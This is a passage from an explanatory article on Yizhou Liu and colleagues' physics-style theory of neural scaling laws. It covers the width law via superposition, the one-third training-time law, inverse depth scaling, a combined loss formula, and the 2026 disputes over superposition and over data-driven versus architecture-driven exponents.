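Liu and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the paper at NeurIPS on 4 December 2025. It was one of three runners-up for that year's best paper awards, which went to four other papers (NeurIPS, 2025). Liu also presented the work to physicists in a 2026 talk at the American Physical Society. The abstract for that talk calls superposition "an important mechanism underlying the observed neural scaling laws", while the NeurIPS abstract says more cautiously that it "can be a key contributor to loss".

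In *Spherical cows & NeurIPS 2025*, the blogger arigor (2025) enjoyed the paper's explanation as a physicist's "spherical cow", a drastic simplification that keeps the essence of the problem. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* set out the practical consequences for general readers. The 1/m law should end when a model's width reaches the size of its vocabulary, because every token could then have its own direction. A steeper law is unlikely for ordinary language, whose word frequencies are too flat, but might be possible in specialised fields with a few dominant concepts. Designs that encourage superposition should do better at a given size, and Nvidia's nGPT, which keeps its internal vectors on a sphere, may be an example. The prediction about vocabulary size holds only if tokens are the right features to count. If a model must also represent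 many more concepts than tokens, their representations would still overlap well past that width.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they observed and analysed the toy model's behaviour but did not solve the model. They also did not study in detail why language models end up with strong superposition. They suspect that one reason is sparsity, since predicting a token takes far fewer tokens than the vocabulary contains. Another may be the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and is good at suppressing small errors. The paper does not cover scaling with data or training time.

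Guo, Liu and Gore closed part of the gap in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (September 2026). They trained the toy model with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were present on average. At small widths, the network split these identical features into two groups, one with vectors of normal length and one with vectors of almost zero length. As the width grew, more features gained vectors of normal length, until all of them had one at a critical width. The loss fell as 1/m only above that width, and extra width made little difference below it.

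Their explanation compares two costs. Leaving a feature out costs a fixed amount, however wide the model is. Including it causes crosstalk, whose variance is the number of features present times their mean squared strength times the mean squared overlap. The last factor falls as 1/m, so at some width including a feature becomes the cheaper option. If E features are present on average, the critical width is of the order of

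E log(n/E).

Above it, the loss is proportional to (E²/mn) log(n/E). The theory is an approximation because it treats the crosstalk as random noise, but it matched the trained networks well.

The result also makes the 2025 argument depend more on what counts as a feature. Nobody has a reliable count of how many features there are or how many are present at once. With 50,000 features and 50 present at once, the formula gives a width of about 350, up to a constant factor, and even the smallest GPT-2 is wider than that. With a million features and 5,000 present at once, it gives about 26,000, which is wider than any model that Liu and his co-authors tested. If the second pair of numbers were closer to the truth, those models would be narrower than the transition width, and the 1/m law would need another explanation.

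### Doubts about superposition in 2026

Superposition is also an important idea in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It drew criticism there in the autumn of 2026. The dispute is mostly about neurons, the hidden units in each layer's MLP, a block that does much of the layer's computation. Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated features.

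*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that explanation. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that led to the idea of superposition in 2020, and now considers it a misreading. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function, from which related ones develop. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which seems unrelated to "iy" without the middle step. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) had one main function, and another 7% or so had two related ones.

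In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its loss by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

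Most of this does not affect Liu's evidence, which comes from the output matrix. The matrix reads the residual stream, the vector of m numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the stream would be crowded even if each neuron had a single clear meaning. In a reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token, all of which write into a stream only a few thousand dimensions wide.

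Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Her position lends some support to Liu's measurements. She also doubts that superposition is a useful concept in practice, but that doubt concerns interpretability and has little bearing on whether crowding raises the loss. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic also still treat the residual stream as a source of interference, since even a perfect set of features would have to pass through it.

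One of Cammarata's findings bears more directly on Liu's theory. Cammarata retrained an image network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300, and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. A small network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If language models treat concepts in the same way, a narrow model has a higher loss partly because it draws fewer distinctions, and interference explains less of the benefit of width than Liu and colleagues suppose. Studying the output matrix cannot settle this, because even a narrow model has to score "car" and "truck" separately, so tokens cannot merge as concepts can. Testing the two explanations against each other would require measuring the overlaps between concepts inside models of different widths.

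## The combined theory of scaling and Liu's views on AI

A language model wide enough to represent all its features separately could still process them badly, or its training could end too soon. Liu and his colleagues studied both sources of error in two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Liu then combined the results with the width law in an essay.

### Training time

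In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu, Gore and the Harvard theorist Cengiz Pehlevan ask why the loss falls so slowly during training, and trace this to a language model's last step, which ends in the softmax function. Their toy model consists of this step alone. A fixed "teacher" network assigns probabilities to 128 outcomes, and a "student" of the same design learns to match them. The standard deviation of the teacher's scores, β*, sets how peaked those probabilities are. When β* is small, the outcomes are about equally likely, and when it is large, one outcome usually has nearly all the probability. The standard deviation of the student's scores, β, starts at zero.

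A student that starts with small weights soon finds the right directions for them. After that it mainly has to make its scores larger, so β alone describes its progress. While β is large but still far below β*,

L ≈ c/β.

Near-ties between the two leading outcomes explain this. If their scores differ by a gap Δ before being multiplied by β, softmax gives the runner-up about e^(−βΔ) times the winner's probability, which is negligible unless Δ is smaller than about 1/β. The teacher is much sharper, so it almost always has a clear winner. The student therefore goes wrong only on inputs with a gap below about 1/β, and the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β.

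Gradient descent raises β at a rate proportional to the steepness of the loss, and the curve c/β has steepness c/β². So

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²,

where τ is training time, counted as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Multiplying both sides by β² and integrating gives β³ ∝ τ. Hence β grows as τ^(1/3), and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training.

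A flat target does not produce this power law. Instead, the student's β approaches β* exponentially, because its rate of change is proportional to the remaining distance, β* − β. The power law needs a range in which β is already large but still far below β*, and that range exists only if the target is peaked. For normally distributed scores, β counts as large above about √(2 ln n), where n is the number of outcomes. This threshold is 4.55 for a language model's vocabulary. Chinchilla's estimate of the irreducible loss implies that next-token distributions are at least as peaked as those produced by normal scores with a spread of 6.87. Language therefore meets the condition, but not by a wide margin unless the true spread is well above 6.87.

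The researchers then looked at the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. After they subtracted a constant for each model, the losses of models of different sizes fell on a single curve, with exponents close to 1/3. The Olmo models behaved similarly. The spread of Pythia's scores grew roughly as τ^(1/3) at first, but then levelled off while the loss kept falling at the same rate. A derivation in which only β changes cannot account for this. Liu and colleagues reproduced the effect in the toy model by adding weight decay. They attribute the later progress to weights rotating toward better directions, but they have only a heuristic argument for this, so the explanation is less well supported than the exponent.

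### Depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that extra layers help language models mostly because the layers all make much the same correction, so their errors partly cancel. In principle, extra layers could instead help by each building more abstract representations out of those before it, or by dividing one smooth transformation into many small steps.

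They measured how far each layer turns a token's internal vector. In one Pythia model, the first and last layers turned it sharply, while the middle layers turned it by small and similar angles for 99.6% of tokens. Hardly any tokens stopped changing early, as easy ones should have if layers built up levels of abstraction. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with the vector following a smooth path through the layers.

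The 1/ℓ law follows from averaging. Each of ℓ layers contributes an error of order 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their total is of order √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the steps were smooth, the loss would fall faster, as 1/ℓ³, because the error per layer would be of order 1/ℓ².

To see both laws, the researchers trained networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher network. When each of the teacher's layers had its own random weights, the exponent was close to 1. When the teacher repeated a single layer, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose to 3, but only after long training. With sharply peaked targets, it was still near 1 when training ended. Liu and his co-authors reject smooth steps for language models because smooth steps should give a fully trained model an exponent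 of 3. That argument is weak if language is a peaked target that models learn slowly, as the time law assumes. Successive updates point in unrelated directions, which is better evidence for averaging.

Liu and colleagues accept that another mechanism might produce the same pattern, and that layers may still form groups with different functions. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", one group of layers seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group seems to pick out the city. Averaging could happen within each group.

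### One formula

In the essay, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026), Liu adds the three laws together:

L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + L₀.

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is unpredictable. Each of the other terms is the error that would remain if the model were perfect in the other two respects. Liu did not derive the sum from first principles. He expects interactions between the terms to matter little in large, well-trained models.

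He tested the formula on about 200 Chinchilla models, using the number of training tokens, D, in place of τ. D is roughly proportional to τ when every step uses fresh text. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, against predictions of 1, 1 and 1/3. The data exponent is about three standard errors too low, which Liu attributes to D being an imperfect proxy for τ. The depth exponent is too uncertain to confirm a value of 1, but it excludes 3. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper from June, Liu and Gore (2026) call the width and depth results from Pythia less conclusive than the time result, because the models span a limited range of sizes. They consider the Chinchilla data better support. The Pythia fit used six models to estimate three unknowns.

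The formula also shows how loss falls with model size. A model has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the sum of the width and depth terms is smallest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ), so width and depth should grow in proportion. N then grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3), close to Chinchilla's exponent. Song's group had assumed this proportion, but here it follows from minimizing the loss. Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, and find that any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss (the part above L₀) by less than 5%. This would explain why earlier experiments found that a model's shape hardly mattered.

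Compute, C, is about 6ND. The two remaining loss terms fall as N^(−1/3) and D^(−1/3), so the loss for a given C is lowest when N and D both scale as C^(1/2). The reducible loss then falls as C^(−1/6), and halving it takes 2⁶, or 64, times the compute. The larger model has twice the width and twice the depth, and so eight times the parameters, and is trained on eight times as many tokens.

### What Liu concludes about AI

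"Scaling up pyramids cannot reach the moon", Liu writes, and he hopes that understanding the scaling laws will lead to a different approach. In his most optimistic forecast, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/2), so that halving it takes only four times the compute. This would require two changes to succeed. Layers would need to do different work from one another, so that a fixed depth is enough. Models would also need to narrow the choice to a cluster of plausible tokens before choosing among them, which would make the targets less peaked and could let training converge exponentially. Halving the loss currently takes 64 times the compute. The change to the layers alone would reduce that to 32 times, and the change to token prediction alone would reduce it to eight. Most of the gain would come from the change to token prediction, but Liu is less confident about that one. He has no good idea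 for improving on the width law.

Liu and Gore recommend studying the coefficients in the near term. They propose that today's language models form a universality class, a term from statistical physics for systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. If so, data, optimizers and most design choices would change only the coefficients. But under a C^(−1/6) law, a design that lowered the coefficient by 10% would reduce the loss almost as much as doubling the compute.

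Liu also argues that training is limited more by the number of steps than by the supply of unique data. In his theory, the loss falls slowly because the gradients shrink, and it falls with the amount of data only because each step normally uses new text. Developers could reuse a dataset and keep training once it is good and varied enough to give accurate gradients. The fits cannot test this because the models in them were trained mostly on new text, and steps and tokens rose together.

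Liu considers low loss necessary for good performance but not sufficient, because two models with the same loss could have different strengths, the wider one perhaps in knowledge and the deeper one in reasoning. He suggests that pretraining should stop once a model can write fluently for long enough to learn reasoning and correct itself, and that a critical value of the loss, which he does not estimate, may mark this point.

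Liu thinks superposition makes models harder to interpret but may also be a source of creativity. Interference that is noise in one context could be a useful signal in another, and might give reinforcement learning new connections to strengthen. He presents this as speculation and has no experiment to support it.

In 2025 Liu said that width scaling was reaching its limits. The 2026 essay says that the three power laws "will not plateau at non-zero values at any finite scale". The statements are compatible if the limits are practical, since each halving of the width term requires a model twice as wide. The Decoder described an end to the 1/m law, where every token has its own direction. Even that would not be a non-zero plateau, because the interference between tokens would disappear.

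Liu takes no position on AI risk or governance in the essay or in these papers.

### Architecture or data

Most theorists attribute the exponents to the data. Michaud's quanta hypothesis, in which networks learn skills in order of frequency, is one version of this view. The machine learning researcher Beren Millidge gives a more general one in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025). He argues that natural datasets have a few strong patterns and endlessly many weaker ones, whose strengths fall off as a power law. Linear networks provably learn the strong patterns first, and he hypothesizes that nonlinear networks do much the same, so a larger model learns more of the weaker patterns. He points out that artificial datasets with other patterns produce very different scaling laws. He calls himself "pretty uncertain", and allows that the coefficients depend on the model as well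 as the data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that scaling works only when many components work well together, but he later repeated his main claim about the data in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (August 2026).

The best evidence for this side comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted how loss falls with the amount of training text from two properties of the text itself. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context: the remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, as n^(−κ). In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore make use of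 context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2κ)), and its loss should fall as

P^(−γ/(2κ)).

They predicted the exponent from γ and κ instead of fitting it to the learning curves. They measured both quantities for a collection of children's stories and for Wikipedia articles, then trained two kinds of transformer on each, and the slopes of the learning curves agreed well with the prediction. They had to use trained models to estimate γ, but different architectures gave consistent values. Liu's theory does not make such a prediction from the text alone. Liu and Gore give the predicted exponents as 0.14 to 0.19, at which halving the reducible loss takes roughly 40 to 140 times as much text, compared with eight times under the one-third law.

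Liu and Gore reply that the theories may describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's output distributions are fairly flat and its exponents depend on the data. Later, the distributions become peaked and the one-third law applies. They say that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 do match early training. They list *Physics of Skill Learning*, which Liu co-wrote, among the alternatives to their view.

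The two exponents may also measure different things. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of text and made sure that neither model size nor compute limited the results, whereas Liu's law describes a model as it trains on a stream of fresh text. Both exponents could then be right, but the experiments would still count against Liu's claim about steps, because ample compute did not make up for having too little text. Liu could answer that the text collections were too small to provide the variety he requires, but he does not say how much variety is enough.

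*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) made a more direct comparison. Attention is the part of a layer that lets one token draw on others. Pehlevan and two colleagues had shown that when attention is linear, the depth exponent depends on the data. Peng's group gave linear and nonlinear models the same tasks and varied how fast the strength of the patterns fell off. When a model only had to copy the label of the closest matching example, the linear version learned strong patterns before weak ones, as Millidge would expect, and its exponent changed with the data. The nonlinear version solved this task with one layer. On a harder task, averaging the labels of the two closest matches, the linear model soon stopped improving as layers were added. The nonlinear model learned strong and weak patterns in parallel, and the reducible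 part of its loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every dataset tested.

This supports Liu's view that nonlinearity can make an exponent independent of the data, but the 1/ℓ law was partly built into the model. All its layers used the same context, so its output was mathematically an average of separate predictions. When Peng and colleagues let the context change from layer to layer, as it does in a real language model, they saw similar signs of the law but had no clear theory to explain them. Errors shared by all layers did not average out, so they left some loss that extra depth could not remove. In a real language model, a fit would include such a loss in L₀.
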